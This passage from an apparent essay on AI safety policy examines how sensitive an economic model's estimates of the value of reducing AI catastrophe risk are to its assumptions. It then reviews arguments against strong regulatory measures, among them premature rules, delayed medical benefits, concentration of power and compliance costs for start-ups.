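The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on how close people already are to the maximum welfare they could ever have. The published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. With θ at 2, they would already have 99.998 per cent of that maximum, so AI could add almost nothing. If they consumed only 50 times the minimum, a risk of about 1 per cent would be worth taking under the same formula.

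The figure of 87.5 per cent is less sensitive to this, but it applies to an economy growing by 30 per cent a year. People there could give up seven-eighths of their consumption and be back at today's level within about eight years. At 1.75 per cent growth, the recovery would take more than a century, so the figure does not mean that today's governments should spend that share of what people consume. The calculation also assumes that the money would remove the risk completely, and nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy.

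Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as doom, but their calculation treats every failure as extinction, so it does not estimate the value of avoiding a future in which people live comfortably under machines they cannot control. If someone thought such a future would be a fifth worse than one in which people kept control, removing a 10 per cent chance of it would still be worth about a third of yearly consumption, with θ at 1 and the other assumptions unchanged.

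The paper's broader conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, would hold even if these figures were much lower. The paper cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since then, but even a small fraction of the sums in the model would far exceed it.

### The case against strong measures

Some critics think strong measures would come too early. Amodei himself believes slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to make a slowdown useful, but the same objection could apply to rules for machines nobody has built yet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic measures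 designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Delay could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this objection applies to a pause by one country or company, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause by everyone.

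Strong measures might also give too much power to whoever controlled them. A global ban would need an authority able to inspect data centres anywhere and shut them down, and a government that gained control of this authority could use it against rivals. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has made a version of this charge, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

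Even ordinary safety rules can protect large companies from competition. If audits and evaluators cost £20 million a year, a company with £40 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with £40 million would spend half its revenue on them. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Such exemptions help start-ups compete but don't restrain the government that enforces the rules.
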